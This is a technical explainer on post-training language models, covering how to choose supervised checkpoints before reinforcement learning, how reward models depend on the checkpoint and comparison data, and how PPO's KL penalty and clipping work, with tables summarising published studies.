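In most of the team's experiments, two epochs on half as many unique examples did better than one epoch on the full set, both before and after reinforcement learning, so these figures do not show that one epoch is best. Repetition helped up to a point and then hurt. That point probably depends on the model and the data, so it makes sense to save a checkpoint after each epoch and compare them. The team also reported the best result from at least four reinforcement-learning runs per recipe, so the scores reflect what a checkpoint can reach more than what a single run would usually achieve.

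### Pretraining data and other ways to stay close to the base model

Ouyang and colleagues mixed 10% pretraining data into SFT. This limits how far the demonstrations can change the model, because part of each update still trains it on general text. Their small comparison gives little reason to treat 10% as special. They separately added pretraining updates to PPO for some InstructGPT models.

Some newer methods change the SFT loss for a similar purpose. Plain SFT gives the largest updates to the tokens that the model rates least likely. If the demonstrated token has probability p, the gradient on its logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is proportional in size to 1 − p. This is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss by p, which reduces these values to about 0.01 and 0.25.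 Tokens that would require a large change to the model then mostly have little effect on training. However, p comes from the model being trained, so tokens that start out likely get more weight, become more likely and get more weight again. This can make the model narrow very quickly.

In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) added a KL term to the DFT loss to keep the model close to the base model during SFT. This term is separate from any KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and then applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They evaluated the models by their average score on three multiple-choice medical tests.

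| Supervised stage | Before reinforcement learning | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 42.25 |
| Plain SFT | 33.44 | 40.24 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 44.10 |

Plain SFT raised the starting score by two points, but the final model scored two points below the one trained without SFT. Anchored SFT gave the best final score, although most of its advantage was present before DAPO began. It took about 0.65 hours on one GPU, compared with 21.6 hours for DAPO.

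The two-point gaps may not be reliable, because the paper gives DFT averages of both 29.19 and 25.97 in what appears to be the same setting. The paper also does not state whether the DAPO reward was learned or verifiable, although a verifiable reward is likely because multiple-choice answers are easy to check automatically. It does not state whether the runs kept a KL term either, so it is unclear whether anchored SFT helped only as an initialisation or also as a better reference.

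Wang and colleagues computed each token's loss weight from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model, which prevents the feedback loop in DFT. One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the frozen model's probability for it. The other, PriFT-mass, keeps a token only if it and the tokens no more likely than it together have at least half of the total probability. If the frozen model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, PriFT-mass would train on the second token if it appeared in a demonstration (0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60), but would skip the third (0.25).

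They compared four SFT methods by their results before and after DAPO. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base, which first trained on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT solutions.

| SFT method | Accuracy before DAPO (%) | pass@16 before DAPO (%) | Accuracy after DAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 23.22 | 55.03 | 42.67 |
| DFT | 36.36 | 57.41 | 39.63 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.65 | 63.77 | 46.23 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.21 | 65.58 | 47.65 |

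DFT was 13 points ahead of plain SFT before reinforcement learning and 3 points behind afterwards. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its lead shrank from 13.6 points to 3.0. With both models, the two PriFT versions finished first and second.

The runs used a verifiable reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with an extra penalty for excessive length. The team kept a KL term with a small coefficient of 0.01 but did not specify its reference. If each run used its own supervised checkpoint as the reference, as is usual, the SFT method changed both the starting policy and the reference. The runs stopped after 100 steps to save computing time, and longer training might have changed the ranking. The original Qwen3-8B-Base had a pass@16 of 66.40%, higher than any of the four supervised checkpoints, but the team did not run DAPO directly from it. The comparison can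 therefore help a developer choose between SFT methods, but it does not show that this model needed SFT.

### Measures for comparing checkpoints

Average accuracy on single attempts (pass@1) doesn't show how a checkpoint's successes are spread across problems. A checkpoint that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest scores 25%, and so does one that solves each problem on a quarter of its attempts. If each problem gets 64 attempts and one success is enough, the first checkpoint still scores 25%, while the second scores almost 100%.

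The narrow checkpoint would learn nothing under GRPO, because its answers to any one problem are either all right or all wrong, so every answer's reward equals the group average. The broad checkpoint could learn from 99% of its groups of 16 answers, because those groups contain both right and wrong ones.

If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and set k to 64. A problem with one correct answer among the 256 has an estimated pass@64 of 25%, and a problem with four has 69%.

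They then tested how well each measure predicted the order of checkpoints after reinforcement learning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

| What varied between checkpoints | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
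| Choice of SFT examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss takes much less compute than pass@64, which requires at least 64 complete answers to each problem. But it is useful for comparing checkpoints only if they learned from the same kind of data. Otherwise, a checkpoint can have a low loss simply because the held-out text resembles its training examples.

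These correlations are high, but they come from fairly few checkpoints (16 for Llama and 10 for Mistral in the comparisons of examples and epochs). Predicting the checkpoints' final scores was harder than predicting their ranking. For Mistral, held-out loss explained about 79% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 about 57% and pass@1 about 29%, all with wide margins of error.

The PriFT results are a useful check on pass@k because they come from a different team using a different algorithm. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ranking the four SFT methods by pass@16 before reinforcement learning matched their final order. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the ranking had one error, with DFT placed above plain SFT. Low entropy might have been a warning sign. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues found that DFT left a large share of tokens with near-zero entropy, and that its pass@k levelled off sooner as k increased.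 Entropy is best used to compare checkpoints with similar pass@k, since higher entropy is not always better and a model that chose tokens at random would have the most.

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons, and open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so pass@k does not apply to them directly. A reasonable substitute is to sample many responses per prompt and have people, or an evaluator independent of the reward model, score them. The best score for each prompt shows whether the checkpoint can produce a good response, and the spread of scores shows whether the responses differ in quality, which gives training something to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that learning slows when rewards hardly vary, which supports looking at the spread. Ouyang and colleagues used the average reward-model score, which is closer to pass@1 and could favour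 a narrow checkpoint in the same way. Whether a checkpoint suits the reward model is a separate question, because the reward model's accuracy depends on the responses it was trained on.

### When to skip supervised fine-tuning

Two applied studies compared reinforcement learning after SFT with reinforcement learning from an off-the-shelf model. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. The model writes each diagram as structured data, which a program converts to a standard format. A formatting mistake can make the whole output unusable. The reward combined 38 automated metrics of the diagram's syntax, ease of understanding and faithfulness to the description, so it was closer to a verifiable reward than to a learned one. They used GSPO,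 a variant of GRPO that optimizes whole responses rather than individual tokens.

Starting reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint was essential for Llama 3.1 8B but largely unnecessary for Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen's diagrams after reinforcement learning were also less faithful to the descriptions when it started from SFT.

Stoianov and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.6-27B as their customer-support agent. Their reward measured how many of an answer's factual claims the retrieved evidence supported and how many of the operator's verified claims the answer covered. Another language model judged parts of the reward, including whether the answer followed the company's rules. The reward was neither fully verifiable nor learned from human comparisons. They tested the agents on 500 real conversations.

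| Agent | Text answers with hallucinations (%) | Outcomes that addressed the customer's need (%) | Conversations answered in text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| SFT only | 13.6 | 80.4 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| GRPO only | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

The last two rows differ most clearly in how often the agent answered. Their hallucination rates correspond to about 36 flagged answers out of 385 and 38 out of 444, which are too close to show that either agent hallucinates less. The agent with an SFT start was slightly better at addressing the customer's need. The choice between them depends on which goal matters more, and T-Tech deployed the agent trained with GRPO only. In a live trial, that agent closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2% for the SFT-only agent. The trial did not include the agent trained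 with SFT and then GRPO.

The models' starting abilities probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Llama 3.1 8B may have produced too few valid diagrams for the reward to separate better ones from worse, and SFT would have taught it the format. The off-the-shelf support model already addressed the customer's need in 89% of cases, and about 31% of its text answers had no hallucinations. GRPO therefore had plenty of acceptable answers to reinforce from the start.

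The content of the demonstrations also differed. In the support study, the team had filtered the transcripts to remove hallucinations, and the share of customers answered by the model trained on them also fell, from 72.3% to 60.2%. GRPO then reversed some of that caution. The Qwen 2.5 14B result suggests that the type of task is not the main explanation, since SFT was unnecessary for one model and essential for another on the same diagrams.

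These explanations are plausible, but neither study isolates them. The models differed in size and age as well as in their starting abilities. The comparisons also isolate the effect of initialisation only if the runs shared the same reward and either used the same KL reference or had no KL term.

### A selection procedure

The following procedure starts with cheap measurements and saves reinforcement learning for the few checkpoints that remain.

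1. **Train several candidates.** Vary the demonstrations, save a checkpoint after each epoch, and include the model without SFT if it can already attempt the task.

2. **Use held-out loss to remove weak candidates.** Compare only checkpoints that learned from the same kind of data. Kang and colleagues recommend dropping those that have both a higher loss and a lower task score than another candidate. A higher loss alone is not enough reason to drop one.

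3. **Rank the rest by pass@k.** Use a sample of the prompts planned for reinforcement learning as well as held-out ones, because Gemma's rare successes appeared only on the training prompts. Choose a large k, such as 64, if the budget allows. It also helps to record how many prompts receive both good and bad answers, since these are the ones that GRPO can learn from.

4. **Check entropy.** If two candidates have similar pass@k, prefer the one with higher entropy, provided that its extra variety includes good responses.

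5. **Run short reinforcement-learning trials from the best two or three.** Use the reward, KL coefficient and sampling settings planned for the full run. If the purpose is to compare initialisations alone, set the KL coefficient to zero or give every trial the same reference. If the purpose is to choose a checkpoint for both roles, let each one serve as its own reference.

6. **Compare the quality reached, and be careful with early gains.** In the PriFT trials on Qwen3-8B-Base, plain SFT improved most, by 19.5 points, but finished third. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence that the model with the fastest early improvement may not finish highest. If two candidates are still close or their curves are about to cross, extend both trials. With a learned reward model, judge the outputs by human ratings or a separate evaluator, because a policy can raise the reward model's score without improving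 its responses.

A developer with many candidate checkpoints can also run reinforcement learning on a few and use the results to predict the others' final scores. Kang and colleagues did this by fitting a straight line between measurements taken before reinforcement learning and the final scores. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, they used five checkpoints for the fit and averaged the predictions from held-out loss and pass@64. The averaged predictions explained about 94% of the variation among the remaining eleven checkpoints. These were full runs, some of which took up to five days, so a developer using shorter trials would need at least one full run to check the predictions.

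## How the checkpoint affects the reward model

The supervised checkpoint writes the responses that labellers compare, and these determine what data the reward model learns from. It also supplies the reward model's initial weights, which affect how well the reward model generalises from that data. A developer can change the source of the responses or the weights separately, for example by starting the reward model from the checkpoint's weights but training it on comparisons of other models' responses.

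### How many labels a preference takes

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a method published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

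The reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where the sigmoid gives the probability the model assigns to the labeller choosing y_w over y_l. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, so they used a softmax over the four rewards instead. Because the loss depends only on differences between rewards, a comparison can't show whether both responses were good or both were poor.

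Random disagreement among labellers doesn't bias the reward model. If the model predicts a gap of g, each label for the higher-scoring response widens the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and each label for the other response narrows it in proportion to σ(g). These changes cancel on average when g equals the true gap. But the smaller the true gap, the more labels it takes to tell which response is better. If labellers choose the better response with probability p, then p is two standard errors above 50% after n = 4p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)² labels.

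| True reward gap | Labellers who choose the better response | Labels needed for two standard errors | Chance that two labellers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 99 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 15 | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 79% |

The formula is rough for very small samples, but a direct calculation also shows a large difference. With three labellers, the majority picks the better response 96% of the time when the gap is 2, and 65% of the time when it is 0.4.

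Developers usually collect one or a few labels on each of many pairs, rather than 99 on one pair, and rely on the reward model to find what the preferred responses have in common. By the same arithmetic, if mentioning a poster's nerves makes a summary better by only 0.4, the reward model needs about 99 comparisons in which the summaries differ in that respect and are otherwise equal.

### Whether a weak checkpoint makes the labels noisy

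Label noise depends on the gap in reward between the two responses, not on their average reward, so a weak checkpoint does not necessarily produce noisy labels. Suppose the rewards of a checkpoint's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average gap between two sampled responses is about 1.13s, whatever the mean. This average is about 0.4 when s is 0.35 and about 2 when s is 1.8.

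Labellers face hard choices when the checkpoint's responses are similar in quality, whether it is a weak checkpoint that makes the same mistakes every time or a strong one that is consistently good. Their choices are easy when a weak checkpoint's responses range from nonsense to adequate.

Book summaries are an example of poor responses that people could still rank. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise short passages of a novel and then to summarise the summaries until one remained. Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries. The summaries were much worse on average than human-written ones, but the labellers agreed on their relative quality nearly 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 2 in the Bradley–Terry model. The summaries came from models of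 two sizes and three kinds of training, so their quality probably varied widely.

How often labellers agree depends on the labellers as well as on the checkpoint's responses. Ziegler and colleagues compared their hired labellers' choices with their own on 100 queries, each with four responses from the initial language model, ρ. Pairs of hired labellers picked the same response 46% of the time for Reddit summaries and 38% for cheerful story continuations. Pairs of the paper's authors agreed 61% and 62% of the time, respectively. Random choice would give 25% on both tasks. Both groups saw the same responses, so the difference came from how they judged them. A developer who sees low agreement should therefore check the instructions and the labellers' work before concluding that the checkpoint is the cause.

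In tasks with several steps, a weak model can also make judging harder by producing confusing material that labellers then have to work from. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to judge a higher-level summary only against the lower-level summaries that the model had received as input, not the original book. They suggested that access to the book might have helped when the inputs were contradictory or confusing. In principle, such inputs could make labels noisy even when the candidate responses differ a lot.

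### Easy comparisons that teach the wrong distinction

Comparisons can be easy to label and still lack the evidence the policy will need later. In the earlier three-response example, the strong model produces good, adequate and poor responses with probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the weak model with probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The table gives the expected makeup of 10,000 pairs when the same model writes both responses.

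| Pair | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Good and adequate | 3,600 | 38 |
| Good and poor | 600 | 160 |
| Adequate and poor | 1,200 | 3,040 |
| Two of the same quality | 4,600 | 6,762 |

About 94% of the weak model's unequal pairs compare an adequate response with a poor one, so a reward model trained on them should learn to recognise poor responses. It would have only 38 direct comparisons between good and adequate responses, spread over many prompts, to learn the difference from. This difference matters once PPO has trained the policy to avoid poor responses, so the reward model would be most useful early in training and less reliable later.

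An experiment by Wu and colleagues fits this account. They trained 6-billion-parameter models to summarise passages, using 5,000 or 10,000 demonstrations. From each supervised model, they sampled pairs of summaries, collected about as many comparisons as demonstrations, trained a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning. With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the final policy was about as good as a model trained only on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

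The team concluded that comparisons are the more efficient kind of data once the model passes a quality threshold. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. Better responses to compare may explain part of the improvement, but the larger run also had twice as many comparisons, a better starting policy and a better KL reference. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came through the reward model.

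### Comparisons of responses the policy no longer writes

As PPO changes the policy, even a reward model trained on good comparisons has to score responses unlike those it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. The Bradley–Terry loss directly constrains scores only on the compared responses, so errors on other responses can go unnoticed, and the policy can exploit them more as its KL divergence from the reference grows.

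Ziegler and colleagues tested one remedy in 2019. In their offline runs, labellers compared only responses sampled from ρ, and the reward model stayed fixed during PPO. In their online runs, labellers also compared new responses from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model from ρ's weights 19 times as the labels accumulated. Both kinds of run used ρ as the policy's initialisation and KL reference, which makes this an unusually direct test of how the source of the compared responses matters.

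Online collection made no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, labellers split 50–50 between the online and offline policies for cheerfulness and preferred the online one 52% of the time for vivid description. It appeared to help with summaries, for which both policies had 60,000 labels. According to the paper's introduction, labellers preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries 71% of the time, but the results table gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. The researchers also noticed that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

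This result deserves less weight than it often gets. In the same evaluations, the online Reddit policy with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 labels 60% of the time. More data should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between training runs could plausibly explain much of a 64% preference. The labellers also appeared to prefer copied sentences, which is another reason for caution. On an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, the online policy scored about three points higher for news and barely higher for Reddit, and the researchers warned that the news gap might be largely noise.

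Because ρ had no supervised fine-tuning for summaries, the policy also had to change a lot before it wrote good ones. The distribution shift for the offline reward model was therefore probably larger than it would have been with a competent supervised checkpoint.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the style tasks showed no gap because they needed so little data. Results were similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels. A reward model that has learned to recognise cheerful sentences in samples from ρ may recognise them just as well in samples from the policy. But summaries can have many more kinds of error, and a new policy may produce some that were rare in samples from ρ.

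Wu and colleagues collected new comparisons from the current best policy in each round of training. Improvements in the low-level summaries caused another shift by changing the inputs to the next level. Extra training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, although the team did not measure the size of the shift.

### Whether supervised weights make a better reward model

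Studies disagree on whether the reward model's initialisation matters. Ouyang and colleagues found similar results for InstructGPT whether they started the reward model from GPT-3 or from an SFT model, but they did not publish scores for the comparison. Later studies found clear differences, which did not always favour supervised fine-tuning.

Two studies tested the same public models. The Tulu 3 series from the Allen Institute for AI starts with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and adds SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute released the model from each stage. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model from each one and tested it on RewardBench, about 3,000 pairs in which the reward model must score the better response higher. *RewardBench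 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did the same with its own, harder benchmark, in which most questions have one right answer among four. Random choice would score 50% on RewardBench and 25% on the four-way questions in RewardBench 2, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
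| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's own post-trained version) | 83.2 | 72.8 |

SFT helped by 11.3 points in one study and 3.3 in the other. Malik and colleagues saw a similar advantage for post-training in another model family. Their reward model scored 68.2 when trained from the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B and 73.3 when trained from the Instruct version.

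The gains were uneven. On RewardBench, SFT raised the score for safety from 64.7 to 84.9 and for difficult conversations from 53.7 to 70.8, but for ordinary conversation only from 93.9 to 95.3. On RewardBench 2, safety rose from 82.7 to 89.8 while mathematics fell from 61.2 to 57.9. Ahrabian and colleagues thought post-training helped because it exposed the model to many examples of safe behaviour and complex conversation. If so, a developer should expect SFT to help the reward model judge the kinds of response that the demonstrations covered, but perhaps not others.

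In an earlier study, *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that SFT could hurt the reward model. They compared reward models built from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, and Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 responses written by a version of GPT-3. They wanted reward models suited to a particular audience. For test data, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the style of a researcher, a business manager, a poet and a comic talk-show host. For each audience, the answer in the matching style counted as the preferred one.

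When the team trained only on these comparisons, starting from Alpaca gave an average accuracy of 77.91% and starting from LLaMA gave 77.89%. When they first trained on general human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA reached 83.07% and Alpaca 80.35%. Alpaca also scored lower on the general comparisons. The team suspected that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's responses during SFT, making it harder to teach the model preferences afterwards.

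### Why the studies disagree

The amount of comparison data probably explains some of the disagreement. SFT gives a reward model useful knowledge before it sees any comparisons, but it can learn some of the same things from enough comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues found the largest benefit from SFT, using what they called a small dataset. Malik and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a mixture of about 350,000 pairs, although the difference between the benchmarks may also have contributed. Cheng and colleagues saw the pattern within single training runs. On two held-out comparison sets, Alpaca was clearly ahead early on, but its lead disappeared as training continued. Alpaca had already seen the instructions in one of those sets during SFT, which may have helped it.

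The SFT data also differed. Tulu 3's demonstrations date from 2024 and Alpaca's from 2023, when developers had less experience with post-training data. Alpaca's narrower set, which came from one older model, may have been less useful to a reward model than Tulu 3's. This is a guess, because no study varied the quality of the demonstrations while holding the rest of the reward model's training fixed.

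Training settings can matter more than the starting point. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the Tulu 3 SFT model on the same comparisons, and scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and number of epochs. That range is about four times the difference they found between starting from a pretrained model and starting from an SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for every starting model, but Cheng and colleagues used one learning rate and one epoch throughout. Alpaca's accuracy was still changing when Cheng and colleagues finished training on their largest set of comparisons. Part of its deficit could therefore be due to unsuitable settings or too little training, rather than damage from SFT.

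The comparison data can also change the ranking of later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning made Tulu 3 a worse starting point than the SFT model. Malik and colleagues' results in the table above show no such decline, but those reward models used two sets of comparisons together. With either set alone, the SFT model was the best starting point, though by no more than 1.5 points. The scores from the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning starts were 63.5, 62.0 and 62.5 with the Tulu comparisons, and 66.7, 66.0 and 65.2 with the other set, Skywork.

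The results favour SFT weights over pretrained ones as a default, especially when comparisons are scarce, but give little reason to prefer a later stage of the same series. The choice of model family may matter just as much. Ahrabian and colleagues tested 40 chat models and found that the best alternative to the usual Llama 3 model improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%, depending on model size and training method.

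### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy's quality

All these studies measured a reward model's accuracy on fixed test sets, but a developer wants to know how good a policy it will produce. Malik and colleagues tested this by running PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. They reported the average score over nine tasks for the best checkpoint saved during each run. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

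They also measured how well each reward model picked the best of 16 responses generated by the same SFT model. This best-of-16 test uses a different set of tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those in the last column.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu start, trained on comparisons that included the Tulu set | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
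| Tulu start, Skywork comparisons only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu start, weak models for comparison, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark could identify very bad reward models, but it did not predict which of the others would produce the best policy. Among the nine in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The nine included reward models initialized from Tulu 3 after SFT and after reinforcement learning, and the resulting policies were almost equally good.

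The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting point. The same pattern appeared with three older sets of benchmark questions. Malik and colleagues concluded that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both derive from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in post-training alone may be enough to limit the policy's improvement.

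The cause of this failure is unclear. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses from the SFT model, so they could judge the starting policy's outputs well. The failure presumably developed as PPO moved the policy towards responses that these reward models judged less accurately. If so, this is another case of distribution shift, and testing accuracy on the checkpoint's responses would not have revealed it.

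Differences in the scale of the scores may also explain the gap, because they change how much the KL penalty counts against the reward. The team found the same gap with a coefficient of 0.0325, but that tests only a small change in one direction. They also cited a 2025 result by Razin and others that a reward model's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's responses.

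The second row of the table concerns the comparisons rather than the weights. Its two reward models started from the same SFT model as most of those in the first row, and they scored well on the benchmark. But their training data lacked the Tulu comparisons, which covered the same prompts as PPO and included responses from the SFT model. The policies trained against them finished one to four points lower. The Skywork set was also smaller (80,000 pairs compared with 270,000), so coverage may not be the only cause.

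Shared lineage may also have a drawback. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that each group of reward models slightly favoured responses from its own starting model or a close relative. The effect remained when they separated the reward models by training data. A reward model built from the supervised checkpoint might therefore score that checkpoint's typical responses a little too highly, including their faults. Since the same-lineage reward models still produced much better policies, this bias seems to matter less than the benefit of shared lineage, at least for 8-billion-parameter models and a single starting policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

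### Collecting and checking comparisons

If the checkpoint rarely writes good responses, the simplest remedy is to take some responses from other models. In the three-response example, suppose the weak model writes one response in each pair and the strong model writes the other. About 630 of every 10,000 pairs then compare a good response with an adequate one, up from 38. However, the strong model's response would usually win, so the reward model might learn to recognise that model's style instead of answer quality. Including pairs in which one model wrote both responses makes this shortcut less useful. The comparisons also need to include the policy's own responses, because the reward model will score those during PPO.

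The reward model needs new comparisons as the policy changes. After their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues decided that collecting comparisons continuously was too difficult. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or PPO could stop the whole process, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. They recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, running PPO with that reward model fixed, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

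Each new reward model can train on all the comparisons collected so far. Wu and colleagues also tried training the previous reward model further on only the newer data. This saved computation, but they couldn't tell whether the resulting model was better or worse.

To decide when a new batch is due, a developer can have people label pairs of the current policy's responses and check how often the reward model agrees. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a ten-point fall would be clear. But accuracy can also fall without the reward model getting worse, because responses may become more alike as the policy improves. Even a perfect reward model would match a single labeller only 60% of the time on pairs whose true rewards differ by 0.4.

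Having two people label each pair helps to separate these explanations. If the two labellers agree on a share a of the pairs, no reward model can be expected to match a single label more often than (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If agreement falls from 79% to 61% during training, this limit falls from 88% to 73%. A reward model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% over the same period is then closer to the limit than before, but one whose accuracy drops to 55% needs new comparisons.

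Comparing the policy's responses with the checkpoint's is also useful, because the reward model may rank the policy's responses correctly among themselves and still overrate all of them. Ziegler and colleagues used validation queries with two responses from ρ and two from the current policy, and later added the labels to the reward model's training data. Such labels can also test the reward model's scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts score differences into expected preference rates. If the reward model typically scores the policy's responses 2.2 higher than the checkpoint's, people should prefer them about 90% of the time. If people preferred them only 60% of the time, most of the apparent improvement would exist only in the reward model's scores.

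## Setting the KL penalty, and what a poor reference does to it

A good value for the KL coefficient β depends on the scale and accuracy of the reward model and on the quality of the reference, so a value that worked in one pipeline may not suit another. With a poor reference there may be no good value, because a large β keeps the policy close to bad responses and a small one gives the reward model's errors more influence.

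### The penalty on each token

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so PPO implementations estimate it from the responses the policy has just generated. Lambert gives code for this estimate in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. Only the policy generates a response, then both models compute the log probability of each token in it, and the program subtracts the reference's total from the policy's.

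PPO applies the penalty to each token separately. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, write out the reward for token yₜ as

−β[log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

and add the reward model's score for the whole response at the last token. Suppose a summary of the beach post ends with "He is nervous." and β is 0.02.

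| Token | Policy's probability | Reference's probability | Log ratio | KL part of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.004 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| nervous | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.060 |
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 | +0.002 |

The log ratios add up to 3.06, so the penalty for this sentence is 0.061. Nearly all of it comes from the one word to which the reference gives a low probability. The full stop reduces the penalty slightly because the policy gives it less probability than the reference does. The penalty for a whole response can also be negative, which adds to the reward, although the average penalty over the policy's responses can't be.

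Ziegler et al. and Ouyang et al. did not discount later rewards, so each token's return included the penalties on every token after it. PPO can therefore make a common word less likely if that word tends to lead to a phrase that is rare under the reference.

### Clipping limits a different kind of drift

PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. For each token, PPO computes the ratio π(yₜ)/π_old(yₜ), where π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the current batch. InstructGPT's clipping limit was 0.2, so raising a token's probability stops improving the objective once the ratio passes 1.2, and lowering it stops helping once the ratio falls below 0.8. The next batch comes from a newer copy, so the ratio starts again at 1.

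Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 256,000 responses in batches of 512, so the policy that clipping measures change from was updated about 500 times. A token whose probability grew by 20% per batch would go from 0.01 to more than 0.5 in 22 batches without exceeding the clipping limit. The KL penalty would reflect the whole change, because the frozen reference would still give the token a probability of 0.01.

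In some runs clipping has no effect at all. Ivison and colleagues used each batch of 64 responses for a single update. In standard PPO, the policy is still identical to π_old at that point, so every ratio is 1. The KL penalty, the learning rate and the length of the run are then the main limits on drift. (The formula in their appendix has the reference in place of π_old, but standard PPO uses the recent copy.)

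### A fixed coefficient or a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

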